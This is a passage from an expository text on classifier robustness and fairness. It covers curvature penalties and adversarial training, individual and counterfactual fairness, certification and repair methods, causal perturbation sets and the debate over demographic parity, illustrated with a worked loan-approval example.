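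Srinivas and colleagues ran a stronger attack from AutoAttack on their networks. Networks with only the low-curvature layers kept 23.7% accuracy, hardly more than the 22.1% from ordinary training. CURE kept 50.1%, the gradient penalty 50.3% and adversarial training 55.2%. CURE combined with a gradient penalty did best, at 60.8%. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 74.2%, compared with 75.5% for adversarial training. Penalties can therefore match or beat a light form of adversarial training at small radii. At the standard ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% by training on ten-step attacks.

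The compute advantage of curvature penalties over adversarial training has also shrunk. Srinivas and colleagues timed CURE at about 500 seconds per epoch, the same as their three-step adversarial training. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a form of adversarial training that takes little compute but collapsed in about half of its runs. With a safeguard that monitors training, none of four runs collapsed, and a ResNet-18 averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. CURE reached 36.3% with the same architecture under a weaker attack. In the 2026 comparison, only multi-step adversarial training with averaged weights scored higher, and it takes several times as much compute.

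## Fairness between similar individuals as a robustness condition

Limiting how fast a classifier's output can change with its input also limits how differently it can treat two similar people. In robustness research, the distance between two inputs usually measures how noticeable a change is or how much effort an attacker needs to make it. Fairness research uses the same mathematics, but its distance measures how much two people differ in ways that matter for the decision.

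### The definition and its link to gradient bounds

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed the condition that researchers now call individual fairness. Their classifier $M$ gives each person a probability distribution over decisions, and the program draws the decision from it at random. For every two people $x$ and $x'$, the classifier must satisfy

$$D(M(x),M(x'))\le d(x,x'),$$

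where $d$ measures how different the people are for the task at hand and $D$ measures how different their distributions are. With a yes/no decision and one common choice of $D$, the condition becomes $|h(x)-h(x')|\le d(x,x')$, where $h$ is the probability of a yes, as *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning* (2018) sets out. If two applicants are 0.05 apart, their chances of getting the loan can differ by at most five percentage points.

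This is a gradient bound with $L=1$ and $d$ in place of the ordinary distance, so the earlier proof also works here. If $h$ is 0.7 for one applicant, it is above ½ for everyone less than 0.2 away, so a lender who approves every applicant with $h$ above ½ approves them all.

However, a lender who does this no longer satisfies Dwork and colleagues' condition, because two applicants on either side of the threshold have approval chances of 0 and 1, however similar they are. Every classifier with fixed decisions and continuous features has this problem unless it treats everyone alike. If we move in a straight line from an approved applicant to a refused one, in steps shorter than some ε, at least one step must change the decision. A fairness condition that covers all pairs of similar people therefore has to concern probabilities or scores. For fixed decisions, one can only certify that the decision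 stays the same near particular people, or limit the comparison to changes in the sensitive attribute.

A classifier that gives everyone the same probability always satisfies the fairness condition, so the condition alone does not make a classifier useful. Dwork and colleagues therefore look for the classifier with the smallest expected loss among those that satisfy it. For a finite set of people, this is a linear program, which standard solvers handle quickly.

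### The ε–δ version

Work on verification often uses a variant from John, Vijaykeerthy and Saha (2020), in *Verifying Individual Fairness in Machine Learning Models*. A score $f$ is ε–δ individually fair if, for all pairs,

$$d(x,x')\le\varepsilon\;\Rightarrow\;|f(x)-f(x')|\le\delta.$$

A gradient bound $L$ implies that, for every ε, the scores of two people within distance ε differ by at most $\delta=L\varepsilon$. Satisfying this condition at a single ε does not imply a gradient bound. With ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, the score may jump by 0.1 between two almost identical people, whereas under a gradient bound of ½ the permitted difference shrinks to zero with the distance. The two conditions are closer over long distances. Two people at a distance of 1 are five steps of 0.2 apart, so their scores differ by at most 0.5 under either condition. This argument needs valid points in between, which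 categorical features do not have.

The variant also requires someone to choose a second number. *Is Fairness Truly Fair?* (2026) argues that most research refines the distance but under-specifies the radius within which people count as similar.

### Rescaling the gradient

A common choice of distance is

$$d(x,x')=\sqrt{(x-x')^\top A\,(x-x')},$$

where $A$ is a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues. Its diagonal entries weight the features, and its other entries let differences in two features reinforce or offset each other.

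Suppose first that all the eigenvalues are positive. In the new coordinates $u=A^{1/2}x$, $d$ is ordinary ℓ2 length. By the chain rule, the gradient of $f$ with respect to $u$ is $A^{-1/2}\nabla f$. The ordinary gradient theorem then shows that $|f(x)-f(x')|\le L\,d(x,x')$ for all pairs exactly when

$$\|A^{-1/2}\nabla f(x)\|_2\le L$$

at every input. If a feature has a small weight in $A$, people who differ in it count as similar, so the score may respond to it only weakly.

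For example, let the lender approve applicants with probability $h=1/(1+e^{-f})$, where $f=3x_1-4x_2-5$ as before. The slope of $h$ with respect to $f$ is at most ¼, so the gradient of $h$ has a maximum length of 5/4. With $A=I$, the lender fails the test. Two applicants on opposite sides of the boundary who differ by 600 dollars in income and 800 dollars in debt can have approval probabilities of 56.2% and 43.8%, a difference of 0.124 at a distance of 0.1.

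Now suppose that differences in debt count double, so that $A$ has diagonal entries 1 and 4. The rescaled gradient of $f$ is (3, −2), with length 3.61, and the maximum slope of $h$ is 0.90. The same two applicants are now 0.171 apart, and the lender passes for every pair without changing anything.

If $A$ has a zero eigenvalue with eigenvector $v$, people who differ only along $v$ are at distance zero. They must get the same score, so $\nabla f\cdot v=0$ everywhere, and the gradient bound applies only to the other directions. The lender's margin satisfies this condition if the distance ignores the direction (0.8, 0.6), because 3 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.6 = 0. If the distance ignores (0.6, 0.8) instead, the margin changes by −1.4 per unit along it, and no finite $L$ is enough. Subtracting that component from the gradient gives (3.84, −2.88), and a linear score with these weights satisfies the condition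 with $L=4.8$.

### Where the distance comes from

An expert can set the weights directly, giving zero to sensitive features such as sex and larger weights to features that should matter.

Another approach learns from data which directions to ignore. *Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness* (Yurochkin, Bower and Sun, 2019) used this approach, and *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks* (Benussi, Patane and colleagues, 2022) describes the steps. A simple linear model learns to predict the sensitive attribute from the other features, and its weight vectors are the sensitive directions. The matrix is then $A=I-P$, where $P$ projects onto their span, so the distance ignores differences along them.

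A score that ignores the most predictive direction can still differ on average between the groups. Suppose men's incomes average one standard deviation more than women's, average debt is the same, and income and debt have a correlation of 0.8 within each sex. If the features are normally distributed, the predictive weights are proportional to (1, −0.8). A score with weights (0.8, 1) does not change along that direction, so it can pass. But men's average score is 0.8 higher, about half a standard deviation of the score.

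People can also judge similarity case by case. Ilvento proposed using a human arbiter, which *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) presents as an alternative to assuming a distance is already available. Wang and colleagues studied learning a distance from human judgements for COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether defendants will reoffend.

The main objection to individual fairness is that nearly all its moral content depends on the choice of distance. If the distance treated race as a relevant difference, the fairness condition would permit discrimination. Multiplying any distance by a large enough number also lets any classifier with a bounded gradient satisfy the condition. Similarity can't be judged from the raw features alone, either. *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026) gives the example of a young, obese person and an old, fit one, who may have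 a similar risk of stroke. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) adds that policymakers would have to define the distance, which is not simple.

Dwork and colleagues accept that justifying the distance is among the hardest parts of their framework. They reply that lenders and universities already use such distances, credit scores for example, and that these should be public. They expect a regulator or a civil rights organisation to propose the distance, and the public to debate and refine it. They add that a distance does not dictate decisions, since one advertiser may want customers with good credit and another those with poor credit.

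These are good reasons to make the choice openly, but they don't show which choice is right. Learning the distance from data doesn't show this either, because somebody still has to decide which attributes are sensitive and whether a lender may use differences in income that also predict sex.

### Training on changes along sensitive directions

Yurochkin and colleagues adapted adversarial training to this distance. Their method, SenSR, minimises the highest average loss that an adversary can cause by moving the training examples, as long as the average size of the moves is at most ε. The size of a move is computed from the fair distance, so moving someone along a sensitive direction counts as zero. The adversary therefore looks for hypothetical people who differ from real ones mainly in ways that should not matter, and the classifier learns to give them the original person's label. The search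 uses gradients, as PGD does, so it gives no certificate.

### Certified representations

In *Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations* (2020), Ruoss and colleagues divided the problem in two. The first part uses an encoder that turns each person's features into a new list of numbers, called a representation, and is trained to place similar people close together. A verifier then bounds how far the representation of anyone similar to $x$ can be from that of $x$. The second part is to certify the classifier at the representation of $x$. If its certified radius there is larger than the bound, everyone similar to $x$ gets the same decision. This second part is ordinary robustness certification, so existing tools can do it.

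The certificates cover only the people who are checked. Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, retrained the method on several datasets and changed only the sensitive attribute of each test record. On census data, no decision changed. On records of law students, with sex as the sensitive attribute, only 51.1% of decisions stayed the same, though this was about twice the 25.6% for ordinary training.

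### Mixed-integer certificates for all pairs

Benussi and colleagues certify the ε–δ condition for every possible pair of people by searching for the largest difference $|f(x')-f(x'')|$ subject to $d(x',x'')\le\varepsilon$. Ordinary robustness verification fixes one of the two points, but here both can be anywhere in the input space. The calculation must also include the final step that turns a score into a probability, because the difference in probability depends on the scores themselves as well as the gap between them.

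Their program bounds each curved activation above and below with piecewise linear functions, and uses binary variables to choose the piece. It also replaces the set of similar pairs with a slightly larger set with flat sides. The result is a mixed-integer linear program. A solver can stop at any time and still return a valid upper bound on the difference, which the researchers call δ*.

They tested networks with one to four layers of 8 to 64 units, trained with the sensitive features deleted. When ε reached 0.25, δ* exceeded 0.5 for every network, so the method could not rule out two similar people getting opposite decisions. Since δ* is an upper bound, this does not prove that such pairs exist. But it fits the usual explanation that deleting an attribute is not enough because other features can stand in for it.

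The same kind of program can find, for each training example, the similar person whose output differs most, and training can then penalise that difference. For a network with 100 hidden units on the Adult income data, this method gave δ* = 0.0007 at ε = 0.2, compared with 0.042 for SenSR. Training took nine hours. For smaller networks on the same data, it took two to six hours, compared with about 20 seconds for SenSR. Balanced accuracy was slightly higher than with ordinary training across the four datasets.

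With δ* this small, changing a person's continuous features by a total distance of 2, or ten steps of 0.2, can alter the predicted probability by at most 0.007. The network must therefore be separating high earners from low earners through categorical features, or through tiny differences in probability around the threshold. In the second case, a tiny change can still flip the decision, and Zhang and Sun's tests suggest that this happens. When only the sensitive attribute changed, networks trained with the mixed-integer method changed more decisions than ordinary networks in three of the nine comparisons, including both age and sex on the census data. For age, 92.8% of decisions stayed the same, compared with 96.8% for ordinary training.

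### Smoothing with noise that matches the distance

Yeom and Fredrikson (2020), in *Individual Fairness Revisited*, used randomized smoothing to make any base classifier individually fair. They choose the noise to suit the distance. For a weighted ℓ1 distance, $d(x,x')=\sum_i w_i|x_i-x'_i|$, they add Laplace noise, whose density at $t$ is proportional to

$$\exp\Big(-2\sum_i w_i|t_i|\Big).$$

With one feature of weight $w$, moving the input by $s$ changes the probability of any decision by at most $1-e^{-ws}$, which is never more than $ws$. The averaged classifier therefore satisfies Dwork and colleagues' condition for any base classifier. Yeom and Fredrikson also prove that this noise cannot guarantee the condition for a smaller weighted ℓ1 distance, since a base classifier with its boundary at the input reaches the limit.

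If the lender gives debt a weight of 1, the noise added to it has an average magnitude of 5,000 dollars. Two applicants whose debts differ by 1,000 dollars then have chances of approval at most 9.5 percentage points apart. As the weight approaches zero, the noise grows without limit until the feature has almost no effect on the score, which is consistent with the rule that the score must not change along an ignored direction.

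This guarantee covers all pairs of inputs, whereas the smoothing certificates described earlier apply to one input at a time. A lender can satisfy it exactly, without estimating anything, by making each decision from a single noisy run of the model, though each applicant's result then depends partly on chance. The guarantee is the right kind for Dwork and colleagues' definition, which is about the probabilities of decisions. Benussi and colleagues, however, call the guarantee weak because it concerns only statistics of the model.

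### Certification results from 2025 and 2026

*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) certified that a network's decision stays fixed around individual people in the Adult data. Its verifier computes a set that contains every output the network can give when the sensitive attribute changes and each other feature moves within a radius ε. The small network has hidden layers of 16 and 8 units, and the medium one has a single hidden layer of 50.

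| Network | | ε = 0 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Certified (%) | 89 | 87 | 81 | 69 | 50 | 22 |
| Small | Seconds per person | 0.78 | 0.89 | 1.40 | 2.17 | 3.41 | 5.53 |
| Medium | Certified (%) | 87 | 86 | 82 | 71 | 50 | 27 |
| Medium | Seconds per person | 0.72 | 2.64 | 10.10 | 21.75 | 39.73 | 98.70 |

Some of the fall is unavoidable, because every useful classifier has people near its decision boundary. Tumlin and colleagues call the ε = 0 column counterfactual fairness, although they change only the attribute and leave unchanged every feature it might influence.

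A lender can satisfy the ε = 0 condition for everyone by deleting the sensitive attribute from the inputs, since the network's output cannot depend on a value it never receives. Certifying the condition is therefore useful mainly for auditing an existing network that takes the attribute as an input. Such networks often violate the condition. Zhang and Sun cite a test of 25 classifiers in which the verifier proved 19 unfair and could not decide on the other six.

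Zhang and Sun propose a training method for the same condition. They start from a network with nearly zero weights, which a verifier can prove fair in 2 to 38 minutes. This proof is little evidence about useful networks, because the starting network's accuracy on the census data was 75.4%, about what one gets by predicting a low income for everyone. Training then sometimes replaces each person's sensitive attribute with a random value, at a rate meant to keep the updates from favouring any group. In all nine comparisons, changing the attribute altered no test decision, and accuracy averaged less than one percentage point below that of ordinary training.

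They describe the trained networks as provably fair, but the proof treats each update as linear and shows only that fairness holds on average over the random replacements. Small violations could remain after each update and build up. They report running the verifier only on the starting networks, so the perfect test results are evidence of fairness but not a certificate. They also don't compare their method with deleting the attribute.

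Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, instead repair a network that is already trained. Their method, ProF, takes a set of people whom the network treats unfairly and, for each one, bounds the last hidden layer's outputs over everyone similar to that person. Gradient descent narrows these bounds. A mixed-integer program then finds the smallest change to the final layer that gives each person the same decision as everyone similar to them.

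The size of the repair depends on how tight the bounds are. In one of their examples, the output is $1-0.1h_1-0.1h_2$ with

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+6x_2),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-6x_2).$$

The sensitive attribute $x_1$ ranges from 0 to 8 and $x_2$ from −1 to 1. The output is 0.2 at (4, 0) but −0.6 at (8, 1), so two similar people get different decisions. Interval bounds allow $h_1$ and $h_2$ to both reach 14 at once, so guaranteeing a nonnegative output with these bounds requires shrinking both weights from 0.1 to 0.036. But $h_1 + h_2$ never exceeds 16, so shrinking them to 0.0625 would be enough. ProF uses linear bounds that account for the inputs $h_1$ and $h_2$ share. These limit the sum to 19.6 and allow weights of 0.051, so the repair changes the network less than it would with interval bounds.

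The guarantee covers only the people in the repair set and those similar to them, so for everyone else the evidence comes from testing. Across four datasets, ProF removed an average of 95.9% of the unfairness on the full data and 93.2% over the whole input space, compared with 71.4% and 72.7% for the best earlier repair method.

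## Counterfactual fairness and perturbations that follow a causal model

The verifiers at the end of the last section changed a person's sensitive attribute and kept every other feature fixed. But an attribute such as sex can influence income, and income can influence savings, so if the person's attribute had been different, other features might have been different too. Counterfactual fairness uses a causal model to account for these effects. The same model also changes which perturbations count as small.

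### Structural causal models and counterfactual twins

A structural causal model has one equation for each feature. The equation gives the feature as a function of its direct causes and a noise term, which stands for everything else that affects it. Take a new lender who looks at income $X_1$ and savings $X_2$, both in units of 100,000 dollars. A sensitive attribute $S$ is 0 or 1, and

$$X_1=0.6S+U_1,\qquad X_2=0.5X_1+U_2.$$

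A person with $S=1$ therefore earns 60,000 dollars more than they would with $S=0$, perhaps because employers discriminate. The noise terms $U_1$ and $U_2$ are independent of each other and of $S$. The lender approves everyone whose margin $X_1+X_2-1$ is positive.

An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) uses a lawn sprinkler to explain how this differs from observing that value. Days when the sprinkler happened to run for ten minutes may be mostly dry-season days, but setting it to ten minutes removes the season's influence on how long it runs.

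A counterfactual applies an intervention to one particular person. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, compute it in three steps, which they take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. For an applicant with $S=1$, income 0.9 and savings 0.6, the steps are:

1. Infer the noise terms from the observed features. Here $U_1=0.9-0.6=0.3$ and $U_2=0.6-0.45=0.15$.
2. Change the attribute to $S=0$ and keep the noise terms.
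3. Recompute the features, causes before effects. Income is now 0.3, and savings are 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.3.

The point (0.3, 0.3) is the applicant's counterfactual twin. The applicant's margin is 0.5 and the twin's is −0.4, so the decision flips.

In some models the features do not determine the noise terms, so the first step gives a probability distribution over those terms, and the third gives a distribution over possible twins.

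### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner and colleagues call a classifier counterfactually fair if, for every person with features $x$ and attribute $s$, and every alternative value $s'$,

$$P(\hat Y_{S\leftarrow s}=y\mid X=x,S=s)=P(\hat Y_{S\leftarrow s'}=y\mid X=x,S=s)$$

for each decision $y$. Here $\hat Y_{S\leftarrow s'}$ is the decision after the attribute is set to $s'$. Both sides condition on the person's actual features, so they describe the same individual. If the noise terms follow exactly from the features and the classifier is not random, the condition is simply that a person and all their twins get the same decision.

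The lender's classifier violates it without ever receiving $S$, because income and savings both carry the attribute's effect. Kusner and colleagues prove that a classifier is counterfactually fair if it uses only quantities that $S$ does not cause, directly or indirectly. In this example, only the noise terms qualify. The lender could compute them and use the margin $1.5U_1+U_2-0.55$, which equals

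$$X_1+X_2-0.9S-0.55.$$

The applicant and the twin then both have a margin of 0.05 and get the loan. This classifier needs $S$ as an input to subtract the attribute's effect. If the lender deletes $S$, the only fair linear margins use savings minus half of income, which is $U_2$, and lose all the information in $U_1$.

The fair classifier fails the attribute-only test from the last section, since changing $S$ alone moves its margin by 0.9 and flips some decisions. The original classifier passes that test but violates counterfactual fairness. The results differ because the attribute-only test holds income fixed, while counterfactual fairness holds $U_1$ fixed. The applicant with $S=1$ and an income of 0.9 has $U_1=0.3$, but someone with the same income and $S=0$ has $U_1=0.9$.

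The fair classifier therefore scores the person with $S=0$ higher at the same income, in effect giving credit for reaching it despite a disadvantage. Silva (2024), one of the inventors of counterfactual fairness, defends this consequence in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, but also describes what he considers a more fundamental criticism, which is that the disadvantage continues after the lender approves the loan. If customers avoid a business because of its owner's ethnicity, the business is more likely to fail, and a loan may leave the owner in debt. Silva suggests that governments, charities or subsidised banks could cover more of the cost of failure. That would protect the borrower, but the lender's forecast of default would still be less accurate because it ignores a real risk.

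Kusner and colleagues measured how much counterfactual fairness reduced accuracy on a survey of 21,790 American law students. The task was to predict first-year grades from earlier grades, an entrance exam score, race and sex. They assumed that race and sex influence all the scores, so a counterfactually fair model could not use any observed feature directly. One fair model inferred a hidden variable, "knowledge", that affects every score. Another used the parts of the exam score and earlier grades that race and sex did not predict. The typical prediction error was 0.873 with all the features, 0.894 without race and sex, 0.929 with inferred knowledge and 0.918 with the unexplained parts.

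They then generated counterfactual students from a fitted causal model. Changing a student's race shifted the predictions of both ordinary models, though less for the model that didn't use race and sex as inputs. Changing sex hardly affected the predictions, because sex had little effect on the scores in the fitted model. The fair models are fair by construction if the assumed causal model is right, so the experiment measures how much accuracy they lose under that assumption and doesn't test the causal model itself.

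The basic definition treats every effect of the attribute as unfair, which is sometimes too strict. In the 1970s, the University of California, Berkeley admitted 44% of male applicants to its graduate programmes and 35% of female ones. The gap disappeared within departments, because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. For such cases, Kusner and colleagues offer a path-specific version, in which someone lists the causal routes that count as unfair and the classifier may use the rest. People must decide on moral grounds whether the route through choice of department is unfair, because a causal model cannot determine this.

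### Small changes that respect the model

A causal model also affects ordinary robustness, even if $S$ stays fixed. An ℓ2 ball around the applicant includes the point with income 0.7 and savings still at 0.6. Reaching that point requires $U_1$ to fall by 0.2 and $U_2$ to rise by 0.1, so the applicant must earn less but save just enough extra to keep savings unchanged. If only $U_1$ changes, savings follow income, so a rise of 0.2 in $U_1$ gives an income of 1.1 and savings of 0.7.

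One can instead measure a perturbation by how far it moves the noise terms. Substituting the two equations into the margin gives

$$f=0.9S+1.5U_1+U_2-1.$$

In feature space, the gradient is (1, 1), with length √2, and the safe radius is 0.5/√2 = 0.354. In the noise terms, with $S$ fixed at 1, the gradient is (1.5, 1), with length 1.803, and the safe radius is 0.5/1.803 = 0.277. The second gradient is longer because a change in $U_1$ affects the margin through both income and savings.

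The two radii measure distance differently, so the smaller one does not mean that the classifier is more fragile. The noise change of 0.277 that reaches the boundary moves the features by about 0.355. A ball in the noise terms becomes an ellipse in feature space, 1.28 times as wide as the ball in a direction where income and savings move together and 0.78 times as wide in another. Like the features, the noise terms need a common scale, which the causal model does not supply.

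### The causal perturbation set

Ehyaei, Mohammadi and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Adversarial Perturbations for Individual Fairness and Robustness in Heterogeneous Data Spaces*, combine small changes in the noise terms with free changes of the sensitive attribute. They first map each person to new coordinates, which keep $S$ as observed and replace every other feature with its noise term. For the loan, the map is

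$$T(S,X_1,X_2)=(S,\;X_1-0.6S,\;X_2-0.5X_1).$$

They then set the distance between any two values of $S$ to zero. With ℓ2 length for the rest, the distance between two people is

$$d(v,w)=\sqrt{(U_1-U_1')^2+(U_2-U_2')^2},$$

where $U_1,U_2$ belong to $v$ and $U_1',U_2'$ to $w$. This is one possible distance for individual fairness, with the causal model determining who counts as similar. The causal perturbation set of radius Δ contains everyone within distance Δ of a person. To construct it, one takes a ball in the new coordinates and maps it back to the features.

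Because changing $S$ adds no distance, the ball in the new coordinates consists of two identical discs, one at $S=1$ and one at $S=0$, both centred on the applicant's noise terms, (0.3, 0.15). Mapping back to features turns the disc at $S=1$ into an ellipse around the applicant's own features, (0.9, 0.6), and the disc at $S=0$ into an ellipse around the twin's, (0.3, 0.3). The set is therefore a union of small continuous neighbourhoods, one around each twin, counting the actual person as a twin. At Δ = 0.1, the margin ranges from 0.32 to 0.68 in the first neighbourhood and from −0.58 to −0.22 in the second.

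As Δ shrinks to zero, each ellipse shrinks to its centre, leaving only the applicant and the twin. At radius zero, requiring one decision throughout the set is therefore the same as requiring it for all the twins. The lender's classifier fails for this applicant at every radius, including zero. Another applicant with $S=1$, income 1.3 and savings 1.0 has a margin of 1.3, while the twin at (0.7, 0.7) has a margin of 0.4. The twin's smaller margin limits the safe radius to Δ = 0.4/1.803 = 0.222, compared with 0.721 if $S$ were fixed.

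Because $S$ is discrete, small steps cannot lead from one neighbourhood to another. A gradient search starting at the applicant would never reach the twin, so an attack or a verifier has to treat each value of $S$ separately.

Larger models may also include features, such as occupation, that are categorical but not sensitive. If two occupations are 0.5 apart, a set with Δ = 0.1 does not include a change of occupation. A set with Δ = 0.6 does, but the neighbourhood around the changed person has a radius of only $\sqrt{0.6^2-0.5^2}$, or 0.33, because the change of occupation already contributes 0.5 to the distance. The simple union over values of $S$ therefore holds only when Δ is small enough to exclude changes in other categorical features.

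The map keeps $S$ itself rather than its noise term because a twin may not correspond to any allowed noise value. In the loan example, $S$ has no causes, so the choice makes no difference. *Bridging Causality, Individual Fairness, and Adversarial Robustness* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2024) gives an example where it does. One feature $V_1$ is −1 or 1, and the sensitive feature is $V_2=V_1U_2$, where $U_2$ is 0 or 1. For a person at (1, 1), setting $V_2$ to −1 gives the twin (1, −1). No allowed value of $U_2$ produces that point, so a distance based only on noise terms cannot handle it. Keeping $V_2$ as its own coordinate avoids the problem.

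### Identifying the causal model from data

The twin's features depend on the structural equations, and different equations can fit the same data. Suppose $U_1$ is uniform between 0 and 1, and only the income equation for people with $S=0$ changes, from $X_1=U_1$ to $X_1=1-U_1$. Incomes in that group are still uniform between 0 and 1, and nothing changes for people with $S=1$. The two models predict the same data, and even the same results for an experiment that assigns $S$ at random, since nobody can observe one person with both values of $S$.

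The applicant still has $U_1=0.3$ and $U_2=0.15$, but under the second model the twin has an income of 0.7, savings of 0.5 and a margin of 0.2, and gets the loan. The same decision is counterfactually unfair to this applicant under one model and fair under the other. The second model is strange, because it implies that the people who earn least with $S=1$ would have earned most with $S=0$, but only background knowledge can rule it out.

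Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi likewise show that neither observations nor experiments are enough to learn their causal distance without assumptions about the model. A common assumption is additive noise, meaning that each feature is a function of its causes plus its noise term. This rules out the second model above and often lets researchers infer from observations which features cause which. But data cannot confirm the assumption here, because a model that violates it fits equally well. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi propose learning the distance from pairs of people whom someone has labelled as similar or dissimilar. This relies on a judgement about similarity instead of an assumption about causes, as individual fairness does in general.

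The advocates of counterfactual fairness accept the problem. Kusner and colleagues write that structural equations are in general unfalsifiable, even with experimental data on every variable, and should be treated as provisional conjectures. *Counterfactually Fair Representation* (2023) also lists the need for a known causal model as a limitation of its method. Kusner and colleagues reply that if several models are plausible, one can require approximate fairness under all of them at once. They also see a serious weakness in the alternative of using only average effects, which experiments can measure. A classifier could favour half the people and harm the other half equally, and the average effect would be zero.

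The second reply explains why someone might want a condition about individuals, but does not make it testable. Requiring fairness under several models is more useful, though it protects people only if one of the models is close to the truth. A lender who included both models above would have to make the same decision for the applicant at (0.9, 0.6) and for twins at (0.3, 0.3) and (0.7, 0.5).

### Race and sex as causes

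Some critics doubt that the counterfactual itself makes sense. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) describes Bob, a hypothetical Black defendant whom a court has judged likely to reoffend. The White version of Bob might have White parents or White grandparents. He might have grown up in the same majority-Black neighbourhood or in a different one. Each choice gives him a different education, job history and arrest record, and Anthis and Veitch do not try to settle which is right.

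The loan example has the same ambiguity. If the intervention on $S$ happens before the applicant's career starts, the twin may earn 60,000 dollars less. If it happens on the day of the application, income and savings are already fixed, so the twin has the same features as the applicant. Using the equation $X_1=0.6S+U_1$ assumes the earlier intervention, because income changes with $S$.

In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) object to the causal model itself. Causal diagrams assume modularity, which means that one can change each mechanism without changing the others. A diagram of the Berkeley admissions has an arrow from sex to choice of department and treats sex as a trait that exists separately from that choice. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that sex is a social status, and that many of its supposed effects help make up that status. If so, one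 cannot change those effects and still be talking about sex as people know it, or change sex and let the effects follow. They propose diagrams of what constitutes a social group as a basis for debating fairness.

Kusner and colleagues consider it counterproductive to say that race and sex cannot be causes. They regard an intervention on race as shorthand for many specific interventions, each of which may be possible even if nobody could carry them all out together. Researchers already do some of these, such as randomising the names on job applications. Silva adds that we can talk about any aspect of race as a cause, even though race is complex.

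The experiments with names show that perceived race can affect a decision, but they support only part of what counterfactual fairness needs. They change the name and leave the rest of the application the same, as in the attribute-only test. A twin with a different income depends on effects that build up over years, and the objections of Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply to those effects. A lender can partly answer the objections by naming a specific mechanism, such as discrimination in hiring, and estimating its effect on income. The resulting guarantee covers only that mechanism, not sex or race as a whole.

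*A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse (2024)* proposes fairness criteria that do not rely on such interventions. On the law school data, none of the paper's four predictors met the new criterion, even though one satisfied counterfactual fairness in the usual sense. The choice of counterfactual therefore affects which classifiers count as fair.

### The relation to demographic parity

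Demographic parity requires decisions to have the same distribution in every group, so a lender must approve the same share of people with $S=0$ and $S=1$. It is much easier to check than counterfactual fairness because it needs no causal model. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that the two conditions are nearly equivalent.

In simple models, counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity, meaning equal approval rates in both groups. If a decision depends only on the noise terms, and these have the same distribution in both groups, then the decisions do too. The fair margin $1.5U_1+U_2-0.55$ therefore gives both groups the same approval rate. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that the implication holds for the Berkeley case if there is no confounding, meaning no hidden common causes. The overall gap between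 44% and 35% would then be enough to violate the basic definition of counterfactual fairness, even though applications to different departments account for the gap.

Silva points out that this direction can fail in other models. Counterfactual fairness lets a classifier use features that correlate with $S$ but aren't caused by it. Suppose people with $S=1$ are more common in some regions, and the lender uses region of birth. A person and their twin come from the same region, so the decision can be counterfactually fair while approval rates differ between the groups.

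The other direction caused most of the dispute. Rosenblatt and Witter start with any predictor that satisfies demographic parity and define the noise term to be the predictor's own output. This output has the same distribution in both groups, as a noise term should. A second predictor that returns this noise term does not change when $S$ changes, so it is counterfactually fair in the model they built.

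Silva objects that a quantity can have the right distribution without being the noise term of the process that produced the data. His counterexample standardises a feature within each group. A similar rule for the loan approves everyone who earns more than the median of their own group, which is 1.1 for $S=1$ and 0.5 for $S=0$ if $U_1$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Half of each group gets the loan, so demographic parity holds. The rule is also counterfactually fair under the original income equation. Under the reversed equation, however, the lender refuses the twin of almost every approved applicant. For example, the lender refuses the applicant who earns 0.9 but approves the twin who earns 0.7. Demographic parity implies counterfactual fairness here only with an extra assumption about how people's ranks in the two groups correspond.

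Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge an earlier theorem that a predictor with demographic parity need not be counterfactually fair in a given causal model. Their result applies when the designer can choose the causal model. But if designers can choose a model to suit their classifier, counterfactual fairness no longer tests whether the classifier responds to the real effects of the attribute. Silva's objection therefore refutes the claim that the two criteria are equivalent in general, though Rosenblatt and Witter show how easily someone could satisfy the definition of counterfactual fairness with a convenient model.

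They also report that two simple methods for demographic parity outperformed three existing algorithms for counterfactual fairness on accuracy, fairness and speed. Silva questions the comparison, partly because one of the three algorithms just deleted the sensitive attribute, an approach Kusner and colleagues had explicitly rejected.

Anthis and Veitch work out when a group condition can stand in for the counterfactual one. They assume that the attribute has no causes in the model and that it is linked to the true outcome only through flaws in the data. The matching condition then depends on the flaw:

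- If race affects whether the police report a crime but not whether someone commits it, counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity.
- If the attribute and the outcome both affect who enters the dataset, it is equivalent to equalised odds, which requires equal decision rates among people with the same outcome.
- If the attribute and the other features affect who enters, it is equivalent to calibration, which requires that the same prediction mean the same chance of the outcome in each group.

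These results also assume that no causal effects cancel exactly. The median rule breaks this assumption, because its group-specific thresholds are chosen to cancel the effect of $S$ on income. Training a classifier to satisfy demographic parity could produce a similar cancellation, so it is safer to rely on the equivalence when auditing a classifier than when building one.

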